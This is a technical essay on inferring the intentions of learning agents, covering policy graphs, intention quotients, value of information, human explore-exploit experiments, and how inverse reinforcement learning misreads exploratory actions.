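| Action | How often the agent takes it | Intention value afterwards | Average afterwards | Expected change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chance | 0.60 | +0.10 | Intentional |
| 2 | 20% | 0.9 with chance 0.25, otherwise 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | Gamble |
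| 3 | 10% | 0.2 for certain | 0.20 | −0.30 | Apparently unintentional |

Action 2 offers a one-in-four chance of raising the value by 0.40. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues set no minimum for an acceptable gamble, so two observers could disagree about this action. If the observer raised the threshold to 0.6, all three actions would count as apparently unintentional, including the one the agent takes 70% of the time.

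Multiplying each expected change by how often the agent takes the action gives 0.07, −0.04 and −0.03. These add up to zero because the intention value before the action is already an average over everything the agent does in that state, so some actions can raise it only if others lower it. The test therefore compares an action with what the agent usually does in that state, and a small rise doesn't mean that the action was unimportant. In one Overcooked example, an agent holding a dish stands at a pot of finished soup and fills the dish. It could not serve the soup without doing this, yet the expected rise is only 0.01, because the agent almost always fills the dish in that situation. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, the expected rise is zero.

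The robot's left turn lowers the intention value for delivery from 0.71 to 0.45, with no chance of a rise, so it is apparently unintentional. That is a reasonable result for an exploratory action, but it depends on the recorded outcomes, not on the robot's own estimates. Suppose the left corridor is clear on 95% of trips. Its intention value is then about 0.86, the junction's is 0.73, and the left turn raises the value by 0.13. The observer would call the turn intentional because it tends to help delivery, even if the robot rated the left corridor lower and took it because of a random draw.

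Speed doesn't affect the intention value either. If both corridors always led to a delivery, the turn would not change the value, however slow the left corridor was. An observer who thinks the robot wants to deliver quickly has to include a time limit in the desire and the elapsed time in the description of the states.

### What the Overcooked experiments explained

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained two pairs of agents for each of five kitchens. The agents in one pair learned together with PPO. In the other pair, one agent imitated recordings of human players, and its partner learned with PPO to cooperate with it. For comparison, they replaced one of the PPO agents with an agent that acted at random. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and proposed three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already had one, and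 serving soup.

The attributed intention probability is the share of time in which at least one desire meets the threshold. The expected intention probability is the average intention value during that time, so it measures how often the agent goes on to do what the observer says it intends.

With a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from a PPO agent in a kitchen where the two agents work in separate areas. It had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. The serving specialists in a different kitchen had one only about 15% of the time. Some agents did even worse because of the desires the observer had chosen. For example, the 77% agent's partner could not fulfil any of the three desires because it could not reach the pots or the serving point. It passed onions and dishes across the counter, which was not one of the chosen desires.

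A high rate of fulfilment, the second metric, is weak evidence of purpose unless the agent also has attributed intentions for a good part of the time. In one kitchen, the random agent had an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time, but it was then very likely to fulfil it because it had wandered into positions from which even random moves would probably complete the task.

The researchers closely examined one run by the agent that had learned to cooperate with the human imitator. The longest unexplained stretch was the agent's wait for a plate. Earlier in the run, its intention values for cooking in each of the two pots were high for about 30 steps before it settled on one. A single move, up or right, just before it reached a pot determined the choice. The agent showed no consistent preference, and the researchers attributed its choices to randomness. Its later attempts to pick up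 an onion while holding soup took place in a state that never occurred in the 1,500 recorded episodes, so the graph had no node or intention value for that state.

The researchers did not count exploratory actions, and they identified none of these stretches as exploration. The arbitrary choice of pot comes closest, but if the agent rated both pots equally, neither choice was exploratory. Researchers could easily test the label "apparently unintentional" directly by running an epsilon-greedy agent, logging its random picks, and counting how many of them receive that label in the graph. They would also need to count the greedy actions that receive it, since a label that applies equally often to both cannot help identify exploration.

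A later application to driving produced similar overall figures. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, used 830 recordings of a car in city traffic, each about 20 seconds long. The car had an attributed intention 75.7% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 92.0%. Most of this came from one desire, keeping to the lane, which the car could fulfil by going straight, accelerating or braking while it was moving forward in its lane. Such a broad desire covers a lot of driving but explains little of it, because it doesn't show why the car braked when it could have accelerated.

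### Comparing the agent with the best and worst policies

Another test for a goal is to ask how much more or less the agent could have done to reach it. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for investigating accidents. If an autonomous car has hit a pedestrian, an investigator may want to know whether the car was acting to bring about the collision, as well as whether it failed to prevent it.

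The investigator needs more than recordings. The method requires the agent's policy and a model of the environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. For a chosen outcome, such as a collision, a program calculates three probabilities from the agent's current state. P(max) is the probability of the outcome under the policy most likely to bring it about, P(min) is the probability under the policy least likely to do so, and P(agent) is the probability under the agent's actual policy. Then

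scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as it can to reach the outcome, and 0 if it does as much as it can to avoid the outcome. The scope of agency indicates how informative the quotient is. If a collision was almost inevitable, for example, a policy for causing it and a policy for avoiding it would have had nearly the same result.

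In the three-action example, if we consider only this one choice and leave the agent's later behaviour as it is, always taking action 1 gives 0.60 and always taking action 3 gives 0.20. The agent achieves 0.50, so its quotient is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and its scope of agency is 0.40. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The example is inconclusive under these rules because the agent's choices in this state don't affect the outcome enough.

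The investigator judges a whole sequence of states by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence. In the main test, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road while a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18.

When the evidence is this limited, the investigator adds counterfactual cases. The program added them five at a time, varying how slippery the road was and over what stretch, how careful the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there, and then repeated the calculation. With the original and 20 variations, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which was enough to judge the behaviour intentional.

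Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three drivers. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, describes how each driver was designed.

| Driver | Cases examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

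The program stopped after 100 cases without reaching a verdict on the driver that ignored the pedestrian, because that driver's quotient had settled halfway between the two thresholds. The ranking matches the designs, which is encouraging, but the researchers built the main driver and the collision by hand to illustrate the method. They did not test an agent that had learned its own policy, and Cano Córdoba notes that a fuller validation would compare the quotients with people's judgments.

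### Why an agent with a goal can fall short of the best policy

An agent with perfect information and a single goal would follow the best policy for reaching it. The thesis gives three reasons why a real agent might not do so even though it intends to reach the goal:

- Its training may have ended before it found the best policy.
- It may be balancing the goal against others.
- Its training environment may have differed from the one in which the investigator is judging it.

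The list of reasons does not include exploration. One could stretch the first reason to cover it, but an epsilon-greedy agent with a constant ε keeps departing from the best policy no matter how long it trains. An investigator who uses only this list might conclude that such an agent was badly trained or had a second goal.

Exploration can greatly lower the quotient. Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row to reach its goal, with three actions to choose from each time and no way to recover from a mistake. An epsilon-greedy agent that always knows the right action, with ε at 0.1, makes each choice correctly with a probability of 0.933, so its probability of getting all 20 right is about 0.25. Its quotient at the start of the task equals this probability, because the best policy always succeeds and the worst always fails. A quotient of 0.25 is roughly the level at which the investigator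 would find evidence that the agent was not trying to reach the goal. If the agent could recover from its mistakes, the quotient would be much higher.

An agent's later behaviour can help to explain a single odd action. Cano Córdoba defines an agent as committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the goal remains open and within reach. Suppose the delivery robot's quotient for reaching the ward is high before it turns left, and high again once it is in the left corridor. The turn then looks like a detour by a robot that is still committed to the delivery. If the quotient falls sharply after the turn, the robot may have been heading somewhere else. Checking the quotient before and after the action can help to distinguish a one-off deviation from a change of goal, but it can't show whether the deviation was exploration or a fault.

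### If the real goal is not on the list

An observer can test only the goals that someone has thought of. When the agent's real goal is not among them, the policy graph sometimes yields an explanation based on a wrong goal.

In one scene that Montese and colleagues examined, another vehicle cut in front of the car during a lane change, and the car braked. The observer's list of desires did not include avoiding obstacles. The program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, since it had a 20% chance of raising the intention value for that change by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had the same chance of raising the value for a lane change to the right by 0.411. The researchers recognised that the car had probably braked to avoid a collision and that they needed to add this desire to the list, but someone who hadn't watched the scene might have accepted the program's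 explanation.

Requiring a minimum rise would have caught this case, but it would also have rejected the correct explanation of why the Overcooked agent filled its dish, where the rise was 0.01. It is safer to report the size of the rise alongside the corresponding figures for the alternatives, as the researchers did here.

The intention quotient has a similar weakness. A robot that passes a charger on every trip to the ward can get a high quotient for reaching the charger, even if its battery doesn't need charging. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose faulty camera misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. When the car accelerates to 80 kilometres per hour in a low-speed area, the method would find evidence that it was speeding intentionally, although it was only trying to drive at the speed limit. The thesis defends this result for accountability purposes because other road users face the same danger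 either way, but anyone explaining the behaviour or repairing the car needs to know about the camera.

An observer could also add exploration to the list of desires, for example as a desire to take a corridor that the robot has used fewer than five times. At the junction, an epsilon-greedy robot would have an intention value of only 0.05 for this desire on any one trip, far below the threshold, while a robot whose rule strongly favours little-used corridors would have a value near 1. The graph could therefore separate the two kinds of exploration here, but its states would have to include the visit counts, because a fixed graph cannot show that the robot is learning. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) suggests a related idea for future research, an "experimenter" agent that sets itself goals about acquiring knowledge.

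### If the states hide what mattered

Adding the right desire does not explain an action if the state description omits what the agent responded to. Suppose the robot that always turns left when its battery is below 10% has a battery that low on three of every hundred visits to the junction. The observer suspects that it wants to charge and adds that desire. If the states omit the battery level, the intention value for charging is only 0.03 at the junction, and the left turn still looks unintentional. Once the observer adds the battery level, the value is 1 when the battery is low and 0 otherwise.

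The left turn can't raise a value that is already 1, so under a strict reading of the test it still wouldn't count as intentional. The observer has to use judgment and accept that keeping the value at its maximum also serves the desire.

The driving study contains a real case of states that were too coarse. Its map showed where the traffic lights were but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. The car fulfilled its supposed intention to brake or stop at lights 83.6% of the time. Most of the remaining 16.4% of cases were probably at green lights, where the car had no reason to stop. An observer who didn't know about the missing colour could have mistaken these for failures or experiments. In the scene where another vehicle cut in, the map also lacked part of a lane divider, so the car's intention to change lanes appeared in the graph later than the manoeuvre.

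One way to check the description is to have a program play the game, choosing actions with the probabilities in the graph. In the kitchen where the longest unexplained stretch occurred, the original pair scored about 108 on average. When a copy built from the simplest description replaced the agent, the score fell to zero. Adding what the partner was holding to the description didn't help, but adding the partner's position restored the original score, so the copy had evidently been missing information that the agent relied on. Yet Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the intention metrics in this kitchen hardly differed between the descriptions, so good metrics alone don't establish that the states are detailed enough.

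Choosing the description that makes the agent most predictable can also mislead. The same researchers give the example of an agent that must go up when a light is green and must not go up when it is red. The light is rarely green. A description that merges green with yellow makes the agent's actions more predictable overall than one that merges red with yellow, but it hides the only time the agent can earn a reward.

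More detail divides the same recordings among more states, leaving less data for each one. Suppose the agent in the three-action example visited its state only 20 times and took action 2 on four of those visits. There is a 32% chance that the good result never occurred. If it didn't, action 2 would appear to lead to 0.1 every time, and the observer would classify it as apparently unintentional when it was a gamble. Exploratory actions are especially prone to this error because they are often rare.

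The intention quotient avoids the problem of small samples if the investigator already has a good model, but it depends entirely on that model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that a correct model is often unavailable, and that if a neural network controls the agent, the investigator would first need to translate it into a policy that the model can use. If the model treats two different situations as one state, its best and worst policies will also be wrong.

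### Separating wanting from being able

Montese identifies a difficulty with the intention value, which combines how often the agent chooses the right actions with how often those actions work. A delivery robot might have a value of 0.5 because it always heads for the ward but finds the door locked half the time. Another might have a value of 0.5 because it could always deliver but goes somewhere else on half its trips. The first seems to want to deliver much more than the second, but their values are the same. The random Overcooked agent had high values for the same reason, since it was sometimes in a position where success was easy.

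To remedy this, Montese proposes the potential intention, which is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire. For the robot that keeps finding the door locked, the potential intention is 0.5, the same as its actual intention value. For the robot that goes elsewhere, it is 1. A large gap between the potential and actual values means the agent could do more to fulfil the desire than it usually does.

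This would also make the test of a single action less dependent on how often the agent usually takes it. In the earlier example, the robot at the junction could deliver the parcel 80% of the time if it always went straight on and always released the parcel at the door. After turning left, it can deliver the parcel at most 50% of the time. The turn therefore lowers the potential intention by 0.30, however often the robot makes it. Montese's planned search for suboptimal actions would use this measure and should pick out many exploratory ones.

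The potential intention is essentially the P(max) of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, calculated from a policy graph instead of a full model of the environment. An observer can therefore calculate it from recordings alone, but the recordings show only what followed the actions the agent took. If the robot has never gone left, the graph doesn't show where the left corridor leads, and the highest value the observer can calculate may be too low. If it has gone left once, the estimate for that corridor is based on a single trip. Montese presents the potential intention as ongoing work and reports no experiments with it, so it is unclear how well it works for rarely tried actions.

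## Telling an exploratory action from a gamble

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give buying a lottery ticket as an example of a gamble. The buyer will probably lose her money but might become rich. An exploratory action can look like a gamble, since it also has a lower average payoff than the alternative and might still turn out well. But the lottery player can look up her odds before she buys, and she learns nothing from a losing ticket that would help her next week. An exploring agent doesn't yet know how good its option is, and it can use even a bad result to improve its later choices.

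Suppose a player who wants as many points as possible can use three slot machines:

- Machine A pays 1 point with a known chance of 0.6.
- Machine B pays 1 point with an unknown chance, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
- Machine C pays 10 points with a known chance of 0.05.

B and C both pay 0.5 points on average, which is 0.1 less than A. C is the lottery ticket.

### What a try is worth

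If the player has only one choice left, A is best. If she has two, she could try B and then decide what to do. B pays half the time. After a win, her estimate of B's chance rises to 2/3, so she uses B again. After a loss it falls to 1/3, so she goes back to A. Her expected total is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.133

Using A twice gives 1.2, so trying B still isn't worthwhile. The try costs her 0.1 points now and raises the expected reward from her last choice by only 0.033, from 0.6 to 0.633. This rise is the value of information:

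value of information = (expected later reward if the agent can use the result) − (expected later reward if it cannot)

The value grows with the number of later choices that can benefit from the result.

| Choices left | Expected total using only A | Expected total trying B first | Immediate cost of trying B | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
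| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

With four choices left, the value of information is greater than the expected loss of points, so the player does best by starting with B. She never does best by starting with C. C has the same average as B, but she already knows its chance, so the value of information is zero and each try lowers her expected score by 0.1 points.

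*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves that an agent can never expect to lose from information itself if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The agent can still make the choice it would have made without the information, so being able to respond to it can't leave the agent worse off on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Howard, adds that the information must leave the agent's options and their worth unchanged, and that an agent gains nothing from information if it doesn't adapt its behaviour.

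Once an agent can no longer learn, the exploratory actions it still takes have no value of information, however useful the same actions were during training.

### Two tests

The example suggests two ways to find out whether an agent chose an option for what it could learn. One, which we can call the remaining-choices test, is to change how many choices remain. A player who plans ahead tries B with four choices left, but not with three.

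The other test, the disclosure test, is to tell the agent the unknown chance. If the player learns that B pays with a chance of exactly 0.5, B's average payoff is the same as before, but she has nothing left to find out, so she should use A however many choices remain. The lottery player already knows her odds, so telling her again should not change her choice.

Both tests apply to the delivery robot. In an earlier example, the left corridor had a one-in-four chance of being worth 80 points and was otherwise worth 40, while the familiar corridor was worth 60. If one trip is enough to learn the left corridor's value, turning left lowers the robot's expected score by 10 points on this delivery and raises it by 5 on each later one. The turn is therefore worthwhile only if more than two deliveries remain. A robot that took this into account would go straight on if the hospital were going to retire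 it after this trip. A robot gambling on the left corridor because it was the only way to meet a 35-second deadline would still turn left, even if it also knew exactly how often the corridor is clear.

### Where the tests fail

Some gamblers also respond to the number of remaining choices. Suppose a player needs 3 points for a bus fare and can use only A and C. With one or two choices left, A cannot give her enough points, so she has to use C. With three left, she has a 27% chance of reaching 3 points if she starts with A and a 14% chance if she starts with C. So she gambles when few choices remain, whereas an explorer tries B when there are plenty left.

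But the direction of the change doesn't always distinguish exploration from a gamble. If the player needs 20 points, she cannot reach that total with one choice left and might as well use A for its better average. With two left, she can try C and hope to win twice, a one in 400 chance. Like an explorer, she takes the unpromising option only when she has more choices to come. The disclosure test would distinguish her from an explorer, since she already knows C's chance of winning.

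A liking for unknown odds can look like exploration in the disclosure test. Someone who enjoys not knowing would lose interest in B on learning its odds, just as an explorer would. But she would still choose B with only one choice left, when learning about it can no longer help her.

The tester must also disclose the agent's own current average for B, which removes the uncertainty without changing the estimate. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that B gives a reward 70% of the time, making B its greedy action. If the tester discloses the true figure of 50%, the agent will switch to A, but this shows only that it had overestimated B.

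An engineer can do this with a program by giving it an artificial record, such as 500 wins in 1,000 tries. As the earlier comparison of learning rules showed, this would stop or almost stop UCB1 and Thompson sampling from choosing a lower-rated option, but would not affect epsilon-greedy or softmax agents.

None of these four rules accounts for how many choices remain, so even UCB1 and Thompson sampling would explore just as much on the agent's last day as on any other. An agent that fails the remaining-choices test may therefore still be doing directed exploration. On both tests, UCB1 behaves like a person with a fixed liking for unknown odds. An explainer can say that the choice was for learning only by knowing the rule and why the designers chose it.

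| What produced the choice | Effect of leaving fewer choices | Effect of disclosing the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration planned for later reward | Stops | Stops |
| UCB1 or Thompson sampling | None | Stops or almost stops |
| A liking for unknown odds | None | Stops |
| A gamble to reach a fixed sum | May start or stop | None |
| Random exploration at a fixed rate | None | None |

An agent that explores at random with a fixed probability, ε, responds to neither test, so its behaviour could be mistaken for a fault. If a schedule lowers ε during training, the agent explores less as training nears its end and seems to respond to the number of choices left, when it is only following the schedule. In both cases the log of random draws is better evidence than either test.

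### The remaining-choices test on people

Psychologists have run a version of the remaining-choices test on people. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced it as the "Horizon task" in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). The horizon is the number of free choices a player has in a game, either one or six.

In each game, the player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts, which she doesn't know. The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In some games she plays one machine once and the other three times, and in others she plays each machine twice. She then chooses freely, and the researchers compare her first free choice in short games with her first in long games.

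The dictated plays solve a problem that Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson call the reward-information confound (*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, 2017). People learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the ones with high rewards. The worse option soon becomes the less familiar one too, so when someone chooses it, a researcher can't tell whether they did so to learn about it or by chance. Recordings of a robot have the same problem, because the corridor it rates lower is usually the one it has used less.

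The researchers measure information seeking by how often people choose the machine they have played only once. They measure noise by how often people choose the machine with the lower average so far after playing each machine twice, so neither offers more information. People in the 2014 study sought more information and chose more noisily when they had six choices to make.

The design also separates information seeking from risk taking. The payouts of both machines vary equally around their averages, so neither is riskier in the way that C is riskier than A. People may still like or dislike a machine because they know little about it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that short games provide a baseline for this, because players with one choice left cannot benefit from anything they learn. A preference for the unfamiliar machine in those games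 must therefore have another source. Only the increase in that preference from short games to long ones counts as directed exploration.

Other experiments have reproduced the basic result. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested 80 students and analysed the 65 who performed clearly better than chance. The students played an average of about 154 games each. Information seeking and noise both increased with the horizon, by far more than chance would explain. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* describes a variant in which young people picked apples. When they could pick six, they were more likely to begin with a less familiar option, even if its expected value was lower.

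There is also evidence that the two kinds of exploration depend on different processes. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in 25 people. In long games, participants sought information less than in a session where the pulses targeted a control site, while noise did not change detectably. The evidence for an effect on directed exploration was modest (p = 0.036). In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, people's information seeking was related to how strongly they discounted future rewards, but their noise was not.

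### Is the noise really random?

Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε, people choose more randomly when exploration is more useful. Wang and Wilson suggest that people give less weight to differences in reward when they have more choices left to make, which would have the same effect as raising the temperature of a softmax agent. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* supports a similar account using response times as well as choices.

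Some apparent noise may also follow a rule missing from the researchers' model. To check this, Wang and Wilson showed each player the same opening plays twice, several minutes apart. If a player picks the lower-average machine 20% of the time, her two choices will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of repeated pairs when chance alone decides, and in none when the opening plays completely determine her choice.

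The students' behaviour fell between these extremes. The researchers estimated that the opening plays determined about 14% of the variability (plausible range 5% to 29%). They treat 14% as a minimum because the rest could depend on things they didn't track, such as where the person was looking. An observer who leaves the battery level out of a robot's states has the same problem, and repeating the situation exactly is a good way to reveal it.

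### What the human evidence supports

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) make the most serious criticism in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*. They gave 236 people the Horizon task and two similar tasks, and 175 of them completed a second session six weeks later. In the Horizon task, information seeking increased with the horizon in both sessions, but noise increased with it only in the first.

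Individual scores were unreliable. On a scale where 1 means that people's relative scores stay the same between sessions, reliability was 0.30 for information seeking and 0.11 for noise. This is partly because each score is the difference between two measurements, so it combines the errors of both. Players also played 80 games instead of the original 160 and had to remember earlier payouts, which were no longer displayed. These changes may have made the results less reliable.

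Witte and colleagues also question what the increase in information seeking means. When they analysed long games separately, they found that people showed little or no preference for the less familiar machine. People avoided it in short games and did so less in long ones. The value of information could still explain this change. If someone dislikes unknown odds, the prospect of using what she learns may offset her dislike without making her prefer the machine. The remaining-choices test should therefore look for a change in how often an agent takes an option, whether or not the agent comes to prefer it.

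Players responded to the horizon even though exploring rarely gave them useful information, which is harder to reconcile with careful planning. In the games that Witte and colleagues used, trying the less familiar machine on the first free choice never changed which machine looked better. In a set of games from earlier research, it did so in 12.5% of the relevant rounds and gave players a more accurate idea of which machine was better in only 9.3%. Players may have been following a rule of thumb, exploring more when more choices remained, without working out what a particular try could teach them.

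The Horizon task therefore supports using the remaining-choices test to detect information seeking across many choices, but not to judge a single person or action. Passing the test also doesn't show that the agent calculated the value of information.

### Exploration that serves the ordinary goal

A program can do that calculation explicitly. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the agent treats its own uncertainty as part of its state. The player's state would include how many choices she has left and how often B has paid and failed to pay. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls this combination of the ordinary state and the agent's belief a hyper-state. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits the approach to Duff's work in 2002.

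The agent then plans as usual, taking into account that each result will change its belief:

value of an action = expected reward now + expected value of the best action in the next state, given the updated belief

With four choices left, B pays 0.5 on average. If it pays, the player's estimate of B rises to 2/3, and her best plan for the remaining three choices is worth 2.067. If it doesn't, she returns to A for an expected 1.8. The value of starting with B is therefore

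0.5 + (0.5 × 2.067) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 2.433

Starting with A is worth 2.4. As *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value on this calculation balances exploration and exploitation optimally. B is therefore the agent's greedy action, although the agent takes it partly to learn. An engineer can see the exploration by separating the reward expected now from the reward expected later, but not by comparing only the total values.

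The agent tries B because it expects to earn more points overall. It needs no curiosity bonus or separate goal of finding things out. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing agent that doesn't know how slippery its track is. It does best to drive and brake a few times at the start to find out, even though this slows its first race. Someone could truthfully explain the braking by the agent's goal of racing fast, as long as the explanation mentions the later races.

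An observer who knows more than the agent can easily misjudge an exploratory action. If the observer knows that B's chance is 0.5, trying B looks like a mistake. If the player knew B's chance in advance, whatever it was, she could always pick the better machine and would earn 2.72 points on average from four choices. Without that knowledge, the best she can expect is 2.433. The intention quotient will therefore penalise necessary exploration if the investigator's model contains facts that the agent has not yet learned.

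Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely practical. The player has to consider only ten combinations of wins and losses on B to plan four choices. A robot that tried each of 20 corridors up to nine times and recorded every trip as a success or a failure would have to consider more than 10^34 combinations.

Designers therefore use approximations. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999 that an agent should add to each action's expected reward an estimate of what perfect information about that action would be worth. Amin and colleagues note that this estimate is an upper limit on what the agent can gain by looking one step ahead. In the slot-machine example, knowing B's exact chance would add an average of 0.08 points to each later choice. With three choices left, two could benefit, for a total of 0.16 points. That is more than the 0.1 points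 the agent expects to lose by trying B, so an agent relying on this estimate would try it. But a single try does not reveal B's exact chance, and using A throughout is slightly better.

Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent explore too little. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7. One win on B raises its estimate to only 0.667, so no single result could change the player's choice, and one try appears to have no value. With 100 choices left, she should still try B several times, because a run of wins could show that it is better than A. An explainer should therefore find out which approximation the agent used before saying that it explored too much or too little.

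### Why a fixed policy graph misreads exploration

An agent that explores well may act differently on two visits to the same state of a policy graph because it has learned something in between. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) gives the general result that the best exploring policy depends on the agent's past experience as well as its present state, unless the state includes the agent's belief. Most policy graphs leave that belief out.

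Suppose an observer records many four-choice games by the player who plans ahead, and B has a new, unknown chance of giving a reward in each game. The player always starts with B. She keeps choosing it as long as it gives a reward and switches to A for the rest of the game as soon as it doesn't, so every choice follows a definite rule.

If the observer describes every choice by the single state "at the machines", the graph will show that the player chooses B 52% of the time and A 48%, and that B pays out on 61.6% of plays and A on 60%. The player will seem to alternate almost at random between two equally good machines, and the observer could reasonably conclude that her behaviour is aimless.

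The test for intentional actions then makes A, the safe machine, look like a gamble. If the desire is to win a point on the current choice, the intention value is 0.608. Choosing B raises it by 0.008 on average, and choosing A lowers it by 0.008. A still has a good chance of winning, so the observer would classify it as a gamble. The graph produces this result because the player keeps using B only in games where B has won so far.

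Adding the number of remaining choices to the states changes the observer's error. At the start of each game, the player always chooses B, so the intention value is 0.5 and B's expected effect on it is zero. B still has an even chance of winning, so the observer would now classify it as the gamble. This calculation omits the better choices that B's result allows the player to make later.

When an exploratory action cannot bring an immediate benefit, the same method makes it look unintentional, like the robot's left turn. Even if the robot used what it found there to make better choices the following week, a graph that combines both weeks would average the old behaviour with the new.

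Recording B's wins and losses in the state description would reveal the player's rule. But an agent that is constantly learning may rarely or never return to exactly the same belief, which would leave the observer with almost no data for each state. An easier check is to compare what the agent does after good and bad results. The player uses B again after every win and leaves it after every loss. If an agent's later choices never depend on the results, it is not using the information, and the action had no value of information for it.

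A dependence on earlier results is weaker evidence. It shows that the agent used the result, but the agent may have first tried the option at random, and a gambler also changes her behaviour once she reaches her fixed sum. The remaining-choices and disclosure tests could help, but they require changing the agent's situation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a policy graph cannot answer such counterfactual questions, because its observed frequencies aren't a causal model of what the agent would do under other conditions.

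## Inferring the goals of an agent that is still learning

A policy graph or an intention quotient can test only goals that an observer proposes by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goals from recorded behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives the reward for each action in each state. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for doing this: to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training an artificial agent.

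IRL is difficult even when the agent behaves perfectly, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If the delivery robot always goes straight on, the corridor ahead could be worth one point more than the left one, or a hundred. Observers therefore add an assumption about how the agent chooses. They usually assume that it already knows what each action is worth and mostly takes the best one, which is false for an agent that is exploring.

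### How exploratory actions become false preferences

*Showing versus Doing* describes a common version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent is an expert that makes softmax choices using the correct values. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the recorded actions under each candidate reward function, and the candidates that make the record more probable become more credible. This multiplication is valid only if the agent's policy stays the same throughout the record.

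Suppose builders have just opened the left corridor. It is worth 50 points on average, and the familiar corridor straight ahead is worth 60. Because trip times vary, the robot's learning rule has it try the new corridor until it has a good estimate of the corridor's value. The robot takes the left corridor on 12 of its next 20 trips and goes straight ahead on the other 8. It then goes straight ahead on the following 80 trips.

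An observer who has seen only the first 20 trips compares two candidates, one in which straight on is worth 10 points more and one in which left is. At an assumed temperature of 10, an expert would take the better corridor with a probability of 0.73 and the worse one with a probability of 0.27. Each trip therefore favours the corridor taken by a factor of 2.72. The record contains four more left turns than trips straight on, so it favours left by 2.72⁴, or about 55 to 1. The observer becomes 98% sure that the robot prefers left, which is actually the worse corridor.

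The observer can also estimate the size of the preference from the frequencies:

difference in value = temperature × ln(times the agent took one option / times it took the other)

| Trips used | Left | Straight on | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 12 | 8 | Left is worth 4 points more |
| All 100 | 12 | 88 | Straight on is worth 20 points more |
| Last 80 | 0 | 80 | Straight on is worth infinitely more |

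The true difference was always 10 points in favour of going straight on. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe how methods that choose the reward function under which the record is most probable generally tend to assign high rewards to whatever the agent does often, even if another action would be better. Using more of the record corrects the direction of the preference in this example, but getting its size right requires a better model of the agent.

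### What early trials reveal about rejected options

For some agents, an observer can learn more from the learning period than from expert behaviour. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like the player with the slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards. An expert who always takes the best option reveals nothing about how bad the others are. A learner needs more trials to reject an option that is nearly as good as the best than to reject a much worse one, so the observer can use the number of trials to estimate how much worse each option is.

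One rule they analyse is successive elimination. The agent tries all the options in turn and drops an option once its average falls far enough below the highest average. The required gap is twice the width of a confidence interval, which shrinks as the trials accumulate. An observer who knows the formula can therefore read the gap from the moment when the agent drops the option:

estimated gap = 2 × √(2 ln N / n)

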